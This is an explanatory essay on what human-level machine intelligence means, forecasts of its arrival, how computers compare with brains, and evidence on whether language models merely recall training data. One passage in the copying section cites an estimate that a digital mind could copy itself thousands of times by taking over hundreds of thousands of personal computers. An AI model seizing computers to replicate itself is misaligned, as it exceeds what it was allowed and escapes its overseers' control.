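# Human-level machine intelligence: whether it can be built, how far away it is, and what computers are already good at

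## What counts as human-level machine intelligence?

Human-level machine intelligence is the ability of a machine to do the full range of things people do with their minds. AI systems already outperform people at many tasks, but researchers have not agreed on a test for human-level intelligence in general. The proposed tests differ on whether the machine must also do physical work and how skilled a human it must match. Some also limit what the machine may cost.

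A common sceptical view is that computers seem smart because they remember perfectly and share a network, whereas people understand things in general, so a machine equal to a human must be far off. This view combines three claims, and a person can accept one and reject another. The first is that computers are far ahead of brains in memory and connection, which can be measured. The second is that this lead causes computers to look smart, which is false if machines solve problems whose answers they could not have stored or looked up. The third is that computers lack general understanding, so a human equivalent is far off. This forecast does not follow from the lack of understanding alone, because a missing ability might take two years to arrive, or two hundred.

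### How current systems work

Most of the argument now concerns language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation containing billions or more adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and calculates a probability for every fragment of text that could come next.

Training sets the network's weights. The training program gives the network a passage, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the actual one, and adjusts the weights very slightly to make the right fragment more probable. It repeats this for trillions of fragments. Later rounds of training reward whole answers that people prefer or that a checking program accepts, such as code that runs or sums that are correct. Everything the finished model has learned, including facts and methods, is in the weights rather than in a stored collection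 of documents.

Developers normally don't change the weights once people start using the model. A user's question reaches the model through the context window, which is the text it can take into account at one time. Putting a manual, a set of notes or a correction in the window can change the model's answers a great deal, but it doesn't change the weights. When the conversation ends, the correction is lost unless other software saves it as text and supplies it again next time.

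The temp lacks continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience gained after training. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI will reach various milestones, Daniel Kokotajlo named this as one of two especially plausible limitations of current methods. The other was the amount of data the models need. He thought large stores of files and regular updates to the weights might make up for the lack of continual learning.

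On its own, a model only produces text. An agent is a model that takes actions over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out, the result goes into the context window, and the model writes its next command. An agent repairing a website can read the code, change a line, run the site's tests, find that one still fails, and try another fix.

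We cannot tell from a model's weights or tools whether a right answer shows understanding. Memorisation means reproducing stored training material, or answering by matching it closely, as when a cook makes the one lasagne he knows by heart. Generalisation means succeeding on problems that differ in substance from anything in the training material. The same cook generalises if a guest can eat neither wheat nor milk and he uses what he knows about ingredients to work out a dish he has never seen. Both dishes may be good, and a guest who knows nothing of the cook's past cannot tell whether he memorised or generalised. People who judge a language model by its answers alone are in much the same position.

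### The main definitions

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game, because defining "think" by its ordinary use would turn the question into an opinion poll. An interrogator questions a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, and has to say which is which. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the familiar later version, the interrogator has to tell a computer from a human, and all communication is by keyboard. The game tests whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, but not whether anyone would employ it.

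Surveys of AI researchers have mostly defined human-level machine intelligence by the work machines can do. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defined it as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. One expert replied that he could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that "most professions" was also ambiguous, since it could mean most of the entries on a list of professions or the professions that most working people have. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) used a more precise definition, in which machines can collectively do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do each task in 2019.

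*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) goes further still. It surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and defined HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". (HLMI here stands for "high-level machine intelligence", whereas Zhang and colleagues use "human-level".) Respondents had to ignore tasks for which being human is itself the qualification, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether anyone adopted them. Full automation of labour (FAOL) applies the same standard to jobs, and arrives when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The dates by which respondents gave HLMI and FAOL a 50% chance of arriving are about seventy years apart, even though the two sound almost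 equivalent, since an occupation is largely a bundle of tasks.

The shared initials, HLMI, cause confusion. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at one point attach the Müller and Bostrom wording to results from the Grace survey. They also describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's instructions excluded. It is best to use HLMI only for the every-task version.

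Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a more popular but looser term. It means a machine with roughly human ability across most mental tasks, and each group that forecasts it has to fill in the details. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has used the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months. The most exact definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, economists and practised forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives it as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much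 to run as the equivalent human labour. It is compared with how professionals performed in 2025, so any later improvement they make with AI's help does not raise the standard.

Top-expert-dominating AI is a higher bar still. Greenblatt (2024), in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, used the term for AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks a person can do by remote work, at least twice as fast and at no more than five times the cost. The AI Futures Project requires only that the AI be at least as good as those experts, and uses this as its definition of AGI in its mid-2026 forecasts. Its practical test is whether the system could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation with the resources of a large technology company. The system need not do all of those jobs at once.

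Some definitions don't refer to work at all. Sarma and colleagues describe one, by Dan Hendrycks and others, that scores a system on ten mental abilities drawn from the psychology of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, a later model that has since been superseded, scored 57%. Long-term memory was among the serious weaknesses, despite the claim that computers excel at memory, because a model with fixed weights does not retain new experience.

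### One system against five definitions

Suppose a system converses fluently, does most office tasks well when the instructions fit in its context window, and proves theorems good enough for leading mathematics journals, but cannot fold laundry or learn a new job over a month as a new employee can.

In 2023 researchers expected these abilities to arrive in a different order, according to the preprint of the survey (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Respondents gave even odds that within ten years a machine would fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee. They expected it to take 22 years for machines to routinely prove publishable theorems without help, and 27 years for them to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem.

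| Definition | Human standard | Coverage | Does the system meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | A person in typed conversation | Anything the interrogator raises | Possibly |
| HLMI | Human workers, at lower cost | Every task | No |
| FAOL | Human workers, at lower cost | Every occupation | No |
| LEAP's AGI | 90th-percentile professional, at up to five times the cost | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Probably not |
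| Top-expert-dominating AI | Top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Depends on the reading |

The imitation game does not test physical tasks such as doing laundry, and an interrogator with an hour would have little chance to notice that a system never learns anything lasting. Being able to prove theorems would not help a machine pass, and proving one too quickly might even reveal that it is a machine.

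If machines cannot do laundry, HLMI has not been reached, and if they cannot do the shop employee's job, FAOL has not been reached. But both definitions refer to machines in the plural, so a separate laundry robot would meet the laundry requirement. In principle, a large collection of specialised devices could satisfy either definition without any one of them resembling a human mind. The survey did not ask about HLMI as a single artificial person.

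LEAP's definition excludes physical tasks, so only the learning problem remains. The system can fail a tenth of the tasks in each occupation and still qualify, but the standard is hard to meet because it applies to every mainly non-physical occupation. The system does not qualify if, in even one of these occupations, more than a tenth of the tasks depend on knowledge that people build up over weeks with particular clients or equipment, and notes in the context window cannot replace that knowledge.

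The short definition of top-expert-dominating AI and its practical test can give different results. Learning an unfamiliar job is a cognitive task, so a system that cannot do it seems to fail the definition. Yet three months and a technology company's resources might be enough to retrain the weights for each job in advance, so the system could pass the test without learning on the job. A reader of Greenblatt's post raised the related case of engineers deep in the computer-chip supply chain, whose work an AI might take over after a month of learning from them but not before. Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI one would hire over any human expert, leaving aside narrow experience specific to the job, and granted that his definition had not made this clear. On that reading, an AI can qualify without already knowing a job, but it is less clear whether it can qualify if it could never learn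 the job.

### Whether and when

Whether people can build such a machine is a separate question from how soon they will. Someone may think that nothing in physics rules it out and still expect it to take centuries. LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 comes close to asking the two questions separately. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Anyone quoting "AGI by 2050" from this survey usually needs to include that condition. Multiplying the 80% by the 50% chance implied by the median date gives about a 40% chance by 2050, though this is only a rough procedure with medians. The 20% chance that the panel won't agree before 2100 includes every way AGI could come later, so it isn't the probability that AGI is impossible.

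Even the 80% is a forecast about a panel's opinion. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how an earlier LEAP report presented a figure as the probability of "rapid" AI progress, when the question had asked what share of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030. The two can differ because a forecaster can be nearly certain of an event and still expect a third of the panel to deny it. The LEAP team corrected the wording.

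The arrival of human-level machine intelligence could mean any of three dates, which Sarma and colleagues distinguish: when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when widely used products and workplaces rely on it; and when it measurably changes productivity or employment. Electrification took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

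The public usually sees a forecast as a single year, often the median, which is the year by which a forecaster, or the middle member of a group, gives the event a 50% chance. The Grace survey's figure for HLMI, 2047, is slightly different. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, and the average crosses 50% in 2047.

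Either way, the spread of possible dates is lost. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a median of mid-2032 for the automated coder, an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. He gave it a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 90% chance of arriving by 2085. His median is five years after the 10% date and more than fifty years before the 90% date.

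People also quote the forecast year without its conditions. The HLMI question assumed that science would continue without major disruption. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what will happen if work goes as fast as is technically feasible, which leaves out any government decision to slow it down. Forecasts can also change quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months of new evidence.

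## What are computers better at than brains?

Computers are far faster than brains and far better at storing information exactly. Their biggest advantage is how easily one machine can pass on what it has learned to another. But language models store most of their knowledge inexactly, and brains still have some advantages, notably that they use less energy.

### Speed and storage

A neuron, the brain's signalling cell, fires at most about 200 times a second. A modern processor ticks about two billion times a second, ten million times as fast. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 120 metres a second or less, but can travel between processors at the speed of light. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave these figures in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI Impacts reprinted the passage as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. For any two parts of a system to exchange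 a signal and a reply within a hundredth of a second, they can be at most 60 centimetres apart in a brain, but 1,500 kilometres apart in a machine.

The brain makes up for its slow neurons by running about 86 billion of them at once, so a computer doesn't necessarily think ten million times faster than a person. Bostrom pointed out that anything the brain does in under a second can involve only a hundred or so steps in a row. Recognising a face fits within that limit because neurons can work on many small pieces of the task simultaneously. Computers are far faster than people at long calculations in which every step needs the previous result, because that work can't be divided in the same way.

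The same problem limits what a computer gains from extra processors, as Sotala (2012) shows with Amdahl's law in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*. If n processors can share a fraction f of the work, the whole job runs 1/((1−f) + f/n) times as fast. When they can share nine-tenths of it, a thousand processors finish the job only about ten times as fast as one, because the last tenth takes as long as before. Language models have a similar bottleneck, since a model normally has to produce one fragment of its answer before it can calculate the next. Even so, Sotala noted that a mind running just 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month every year.

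Computers also store things exactly. A database returns the same characters that someone put into it every time. People rebuild a memory from fragments and fill the gaps with whatever seems plausible. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, illustrates this with John Dean's Watergate testimony, according to TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a summary of one of his talks. Dean, a White House lawyer, testified about his conversations with President Nixon, and recordings later showed that he had the gist largely right but many of the details wrong.

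It is harder to say how much a brain holds. Bostrom cited an estimate of one billion bits for an adult, or 125 megabytes, which is far less than a cheap phone holds. Heffernan's *Thoughts on Thinking* gives figures that imply a much larger number. The brain has more than 100 trillion connections, and measurements in rats suggest that each can hold about 4.7 bits, for a total of 470 trillion bits, almost half a million times Bostrom's figure. The lower estimate is for what a person has retained, while the higher one is for what the connections could hold. A computer can easily store more facts than a person can remember and state, but we don't know how its storage compares with everything a brain holds, including skills such as riding a bicycle.

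### Copying

A trained model is a file, so it can be copied quickly. If it has a trillion weights and each takes up two bytes, the file is two terabytes, and a connection running at ten gigabits a second can copy it in under half an hour. Sotala compared copying a digital mind with raising a child, which takes nine months of pregnancy and then two or three decades before the child can do productive work. In the United States, the first 18 years cost between $216,000 and $252,000 at the prices Sotala quoted. A copy of a model also starts with everything the original had learned, while a child has to learn from scratch.

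Copying a model is easy, but each copy needs hardware to run. Sotala estimated that one digital mind could make 12,000 copies of itself by taking over 350,000 personal computers, each a hundred times as powerful as those of 2012. The estimate assumed that a mind needs ten trillion operations a second. If it needs a hundred times as many, the same computers could run only 120 copies.

A thousand copies of a model are also less useful than a thousand people for catching mistakes. If the model tends to misread a certain clause in a contract, every copy will tend to misread it too. A second lawyer has had different teachers and clients, and may well notice what the first one missed.

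### Pooling what the copies learn

Hinton thinks the most important difference is that a digital network can run on any suitable machine. A weight of 2.4 means the same thing on every computer that follows the same instructions. If a fire destroys the computer, the network can run on another one as long as someone has kept the file. Hinton calls such a network immortal in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*

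When a person dies, their knowledge is lost except for what they taught others or wrote down, because a brain's connection strengths work only with its own neurons. In a 2025 interview (The Singju Post, *Godfather of AI*, 2025), Hinton said that seeing all the connection strengths in another person's brain wouldn't help him, because his own neurons behave slightly differently and are connected differently.

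Teaching is slow because it goes through language. In information theory, the less a listener expects a word, the more information it carries, and a word given probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. Hinton's example is the phrase "fish and chips". If a listener who has heard "fish and" gives "chips" an even chance, the word carries one bit. If the speaker instead says "cucumber", which the listener gave a one-in-a-thousand chance, it carries about ten bits. Hinton's rough figure for a whole sentence is 100 bits, which is what twenty words carry at an average of five bits each. He thinks people are lucky to transfer ten bits a second.

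Copies of a model can exchange changes to their weights instead of sentences. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimates that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they do this. That is as much information as ten billion sentences, which would take a person more than 3,000 years to speak at ten bits a second.

The copies combine their changes by averaging them. Take a tiny network with two weights, 2.4 and 1.0, and make two copies. The first processes chemistry papers, and the training calculation says that its first weight should go up by 0.2. The second processes court judgments, and the calculation says that its second weight should go down by 0.2. The average change is an increase of 0.1 in the first weight and a decrease of 0.1 in the second, so both copies move to 2.5 and 0.9. They are identical again, and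 each has learned a little from material that only the other processed. For any number of copies, N, the rule is:

new weights = old weights + (change 1 + change 2 + … + change N) / N

If the copies average after every step, the result is essentially the same as if one network had processed all the material in larger batches. The copies finish much sooner, because a thousand of them can each process a thousandth of the material. Hinton says this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 could learn thousands of times more than any one person.

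The trillion-bit figure probably overstates the advantage, because it measures how much the copies exchange, not how much they learn. Many of the changes are tiny, repeat what other copies found, or cancel out, whereas the 100 bits in a sentence count only what the listener could not have predicted. In the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton describes digital networks as millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information, and in the 2025 interview he describes them as billions of times better. Even the lower figure is a very large advantage.

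A more serious objection is that the chatbots people use don't learn this way. OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?") criticises Hinton for giving the public the impression that they do. Because the weights normally stay fixed after release, the copies have no changes to pool. If someone teaches a chatbot a family recipe, the copies talking to other people don't learn it. Hinton's argument describes how a company trains a model, and it would apply to models in use only if companies kept updating the weights.

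The article also covers the case where one copy's experience calls for raising a weight and another's calls for lowering it. This is less of a problem, because opposite changes cancel in the average, and ordinary training already relies on that. Hinton explained why in Mounk's podcast interview *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*. A change that helps a network recognise one picture of a bird may make it worse on others, so the change should be tested on a few hundred pictures before it is made.

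### Lists of digital advantages

Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, singled out "connectivity and updatability" as abilities that AI has and people lack. Two human drivers approaching a junction can misread each other and crash, whereas two self-driving cars could act as parts of one system. If the World Health Organization identifies a new disease, it can't immediately inform every human doctor, but a company could update billions of AI doctors almost at once. A wrong update would reach patients just as quickly. Harari concluded that it might make sense to replace everyone in some jobs with computers, even if some individuals still did the work better.

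Machines can swap memories directly only if they use a standard format, as Bostrom noted. Direct copying works for files, but not between arbitrary neural networks. If two companies train networks separately, the same weight has a different function in each, and averaging the two networks usually produces one that barely works. The psychologists Jessica Tracy and Kristin Laurin exaggerated when they wrote in *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) that machines can literally read each other's minds, and compared this to copying the contents of one PC onto another.

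Bostrom listed ten advantages of digital minds, five in hardware and five in software. Sotala grouped similar advantages into hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and the absence of human handicaps. Both were writing about future machines, and current language models have only some of these advantages.

| Advantage | Who listed it | Do language models have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster parts, and room for more of them | Both | Yes, at a cost in chips and electricity |
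| No tiredness or boredom | Both | Yes |
| Quick, exact copying | Both | Yes |
| Sharing memories and skills | Both | In training; after release, mostly as text |
| Copies that all pursue the same goal | Both | Partly; copies start out the same but can receive conflicting instructions |
| A design that is easy to change and test | Both | Partly; developers can retrain the weights but can't read most of them |
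| New mental modules for fields such as programming | Both | Partly; extra training and tools do some of this |
| Freedom from human biases | Sotala | No; models pick up many biases from human writing |

Sotala thought that most of a digital mind's advantages, apart from hardware and copying, depend on whether people or the machines themselves can understand and modify it. Developers can change every weight in today's networks, but they seldom know in advance what changing a particular one will do.

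### What brains do better

The brain runs on about 20 watts, according to a 2021 paper that Heffernan cites. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, which would power about 2.8 billion brains. Much of that electricity goes to video, email and other ordinary computing rather than AI.

Digital computers need extra energy to be exact. To give the same result on every machine, a chip has to push each of its switches clearly into one of two states, and multiplying two numbers takes many switches. A brain uses analog signals, which vary continuously, and works with the particular behavior of its own cells. Hinton has suggested that engineers could save energy by building analog computers that learn in the same way. But a network trained on one such computer would not run properly on another, and its knowledge would be lost when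 the hardware failed. A new analog machine would have to learn by imitating the old one's answers, which Hinton compares to education and describes as slow and painful.

A computer can draw more power than a brain and still use less energy on a task if it finishes sooner. A brain uses 20 watt-hours in an hour, while a computer that draws 1,000 watts but does the same work in a minute uses about 17 watt-hours. The brain's energy advantage is clearest in tasks where speed doesn't help, such as watching over a sleeping child all night.

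Brains also learn from far less experience than language models do. In the interview with Mounk, Hinton said that people live for only about two billion seconds, or 63 years, and have about 100 trillion connections, which is 50,000 for every second of life. The largest language models have about a trillion connections and learn from trillions of examples. Hinton thinks the two are solving somewhat different problems, since a brain has many connections and little experience, while a model has to fit a great deal of experience into few connections. The brain may therefore use a different learning method, but nobody knows what it is.

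In some fields a machine can make up for this by producing its own experience. Harari describes how AlphaZero, a Google program, learned chess in four hours by playing against itself, then played 100 games against a leading chess program and lost none. This works in chess because the rules determine who has won. A machine can't learn nursing this way because, like a trainee nurse, it can't practise on patients a million times overnight.

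### Is a computer's memory perfect?

An AI system can draw on three kinds of memory. Only one kind, files and databases, returns exactly what someone put into it, and that information may have been wrong to begin with.

A language model's context window holds text almost exactly, often hundreds of thousands of words of it, whereas human working memory holds four or five items. But a model can overlook a paragraph in a long document or confuse two similar names. If the text is too long for the window, software has to omit or summarize some of it.

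The weights are lossy, meaning they keep much of the training material but not all of it. Suppose a model with a trillion weights trains on 20 trillion fragments of text, averaging four bytes each. The text takes up 80 terabytes, and the weights take up two. The model can't keep an exact copy of everything, though it may reproduce some passages word for word.

Hinton argues that this shortage of space forces a network to find what different things have in common. Before GPT-4 could search the web, he asked it why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. It answered that both are chain reactions, on very different scales of time and energy. A hotter heap produces heat faster, just as a bomb with more neutrons produces neutrons faster. Storing the idea of a chain reaction once, along with the differences between cases, takes less room than storing every case separately. But details get lost. The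 model usually retains a fact that appeared thousands of times in training, but it may lose one that appeared only once. It may then give a plausible but false answer, much as Dean did in his testimony.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a small hotel's telephone number. If the chatbot can't search and the number isn't in the conversation, the answer has to come from the model's weights, and it may be a convincing number that belongs to nobody. If the user has pasted in the hotel's booking email, the model can copy the number from the context window. If the chatbot can search, ordinary software fetches the hotel's web page and puts the text into the window, and the model copies the number from there.

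The weights affect the answer in all three cases, because they determine how the model uses the text it is given. A chatbot connected to a flawless database can still copy the wrong line. A link under the answer shows that the software found a page, but the number may still have come from the weights, so the user has to open the page to check.

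## Do today's AI systems only recall what they have stored?

Today's AI systems recall a great deal, but they can also find new answers. In 2026 they solved problems whose answers nobody had written down, and one answer overturned an assumption behind hundreds of published results. It was easier to argue that they only retrieve stored text in 2024, when adding one irrelevant remark to a school maths problem could make a good model get it wrong.

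### The case for recall

The best-known advocate of the recall view is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist. In a 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, he granted that a language model might soon feel like having someone with a PhD sitting next to you. But he said it would really be a gigantic memory with a way of retrieving things from it, and couldn't invent solutions to new problems. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes the same interview, in which he ruled out reaching human-level AI just by making language models bigger.

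The design of these models partly supports his view. Most language models use a type of network called a transformer. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation in the journal *Dædalus*, LeCun describes the transformer as a stack of associative memory modules. An associative memory returns whatever best matches a cue, as a few notes can bring back a whole song. Each layer compares the fragments of text with one another and mixes in information from those that match.

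The parts of today's AI systems can fairly be described as recalling what they have stored, but a whole system may be able to do more than that. A person doing long division also recalls stored facts, such as 7 × 8 = 56, and can still arrive at an answer that nobody has calculated before.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is not intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its experience and built-in knowledge into skill at tasks it hasn't met before. Two people may end up equally skilled at a card game, but if one needed ten hands to get there and the other needed ten million, the first is far better at learning. On this view, a model that passes a law exam after reading much of the internet hasn't shown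 much intelligence.

LeCun's claim is easier to test. If a language model is only a memory with retrieval, it should do well on familiar problems and badly on versions that differ in substance. It should never solve a problem that none of the people whose work it was trained on could solve. Chollet's objection could still hold if the model passed those tests, because the model might have needed vastly more experience than a person.

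### How much a model can store

Until recently, researchers usually tested for memorisation by giving a model the start of a passage from its training data and checking whether it produced the rest. This test can mislead, because a model that completes "2¹⁰⁰ =" with the correct 31 digits may have memorised the number or may have calculated it.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorisation by compression instead. A model that has memorised a passage can predict it well, so anyone who has the model can store the passage in fewer bits. Some of the saving comes from general patterns, such as grammar or arithmetic, so the researchers count only the rest as memorisation.

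To eliminate general patterns, they trained small models on random strings. Each string had 64 fragments, each picked at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each choice carries 11 bits, so a string carries 704 bits, and nothing in one string helps to predict another. If the trained model can encode the strings in fewer than 704 bits each, it must have memorised part of them.

The researchers trained models of 100,000 to 20 million weights on larger and larger sets of strings. Each model stored more until it was full. One with 6.86 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 strings. Overall, the models held about 3.6 bits per weight.

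The figure of 3.6 bits per weight depends on the conditions. Morris and colleagues regard it as a lower bound, since training may not find the best way to pack information into the weights. Individual models held between 2.9 and 3.9 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra space went unused. An earlier estimate, made by a different method, was about 2 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed a similar procedure with another family of small transformers and found about 0.8 bits per weight.

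At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights could hold 450 gigabytes. The 20 trillion fragments of training text in the earlier example take up 80 terabytes, about 180 times as much. Ordinary text is predictable and can be compressed, so that comparison exaggerates the shortage. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English carries about one bit per letter for a reader who makes full use of the preceding text. At that rate, the training text shrinks to 10 terabytes, which is still 22 times what the model can hold, or 100 times at the lower estimate of 0.8 bits per weight. Either way, the model has to compress most of its training text into general patterns or lose it.

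Applying the figure to a model with a trillion weights is an assumption, since the largest model in the random-string experiment was 50,000 times smaller. Large models may store either more or less information per weight, and developers train them differently.

The same researchers repeated the experiment with real text. The models memorised individual passages until they were full, and their predictions on new text began to improve only after that. This fits Hinton's argument that a shortage of space forces a network to find what different things have in common. When the training set was large enough, a model could complete passages it had trained on hardly more often than passages it had never seen. A correct completion is therefore weak evidence that the model memorised the passage.

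Today's AI systems could still recall a lot. The English Wikipedia would fit into 450 gigabytes many times over. Morris and colleagues also removed duplicates from their text, whereas a famous speech may appear online thousands of times. A system with limited capacity could also remember the outline of a familiar problem and fit new numbers into it, which would take less capacity.

### Altered maths problems

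Researchers tested for recall by changing problems that models seemed to have mastered. Most started with GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a set of more than a thousand new problems of the same style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models showed little or no drop.

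*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports a more damaging result. The researchers turned GSM8K problems into templates so that a program could swap the names and numbers. Scores usually fell when the numbers changed. The researchers then added irrelevant remarks to problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. Such remarks cut the models' scores by up to 65%.

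At the time, this was good evidence that the models were matching problems to familiar patterns. In school problems, a number near the end usually matters, and "but" often comes before a number to subtract. Children can make the same mistake, but those who understand the question usually make it less often.

Newer models do much better on GSM1k, even when they can't write out their reasoning (their "chain of thought", or CoT) before answering, as language models normally do. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 97% of GSM1k right when it had to answer at once, without writing any steps. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored 84% without written steps.

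Newer models may have trained on GSM1k, which is now public, so the 97% result is weaker evidence against recall than it would have been in 2024. The result does show that the models no longer need to write out their working for school maths. To rule out recall, researchers need problems that don't resemble the old ones at all.

### Puzzles designed to defeat memory

Chollet designed a test along these lines, called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to fill every closed outline with yellow. Each puzzle has a different rule, so remembering old puzzles is of limited use. Most people can solve the puzzles using basic ideas such as counting and symmetry.

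Language models did badly on the first version for years. GPT-4o, one of the best models of 2024, scored about 5%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which wrote long chains of reasoning before answering, scored 87.5% using a very large amount of computing. Defenders of the recall view could reasonably say that this score came from the written reasoning, and that the underlying network still only recalled what it had stored.

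GPT-6 Astra's results without written steps make that harder to say. It solved 92% of the puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and 55% of those from ARC-AGI-2, a more difficult version that came out in 2025. GPT-5.5 had managed 28% and 1%. Other scores rose too, though by very different amounts:

| Test, without written steps | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GSM1k | 84% | 97% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
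| ARC-AGI-1 | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (a number puzzle) | 3% | 15% |

These ARC-AGI puzzles are also public, so part of the improvement may come from training on them or similar ones. I doubt this explains most of it, because Astra also improved on unrelated tasks. In one of them, the model must look up an item, use the answer to look up the next, and so on. GPT-5.5 got 63% right, while Astra made no mistakes in chains of up to ten steps.

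ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with 135 small games. Players have to find out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this as a change from passive reasoning to adapting on the fly. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, by the blogger ddxgz, reports ARC Prize's results from that spring on games that developers could not freely study. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, against a human baseline of 100%, although both models were close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-2.

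By the end of July, an agent called Tycho had scored 100% on the public demonstration games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Tycho keeps a record of each game and can have a program written that simulates the game's rules. Before using the program to plan, it tests the program against what has happened in the game so far. Another agent, Retrodict, must show that its guess at the rules reproduces the recorded moves before it can make new ones.

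This is a large change in four months, but the 0.43% and 100% scores come from different tests. The developers could study the demonstration games in advance, and people had designed the software that made the model check its guesses. The result still shows that a model with the right software can learn the rules of a game by experiment.

Chollet still has a point about efficiency. Tycho's run cost $2,986, and a few volunteers could probably have played the same games for much less. This is why ARC Prize plots each system's score against its cost. But a system that learns slowly or expensively still learns, so LeCun's stronger claim doesn't follow from Chollet's.

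### Problems nobody had solved

An unsolved problem is the best test of whether an AI system can do more than recall, because there is no answer to remember. The computer scientist Donald Knuth said he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI when he had just learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks (quoted in Willison, March 2026). AI systems solved much more famous problems in autumn 2026.

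One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. 3-SAT is like planning a party under rules such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carl stays away". Each rule mentions up to three people, and the problem is to decide whether any guest list satisfies every rule. With 50 possible guests there are about a quadrillion lists, and each extra guest doubles the number.

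Clever methods avoid checking every list. But according to ETH, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, any method must still take at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of guests and c is some fixed number above zero. The minimum worst-case work would then grow by a fixed factor with each extra guest, even if that factor were only 1.001.

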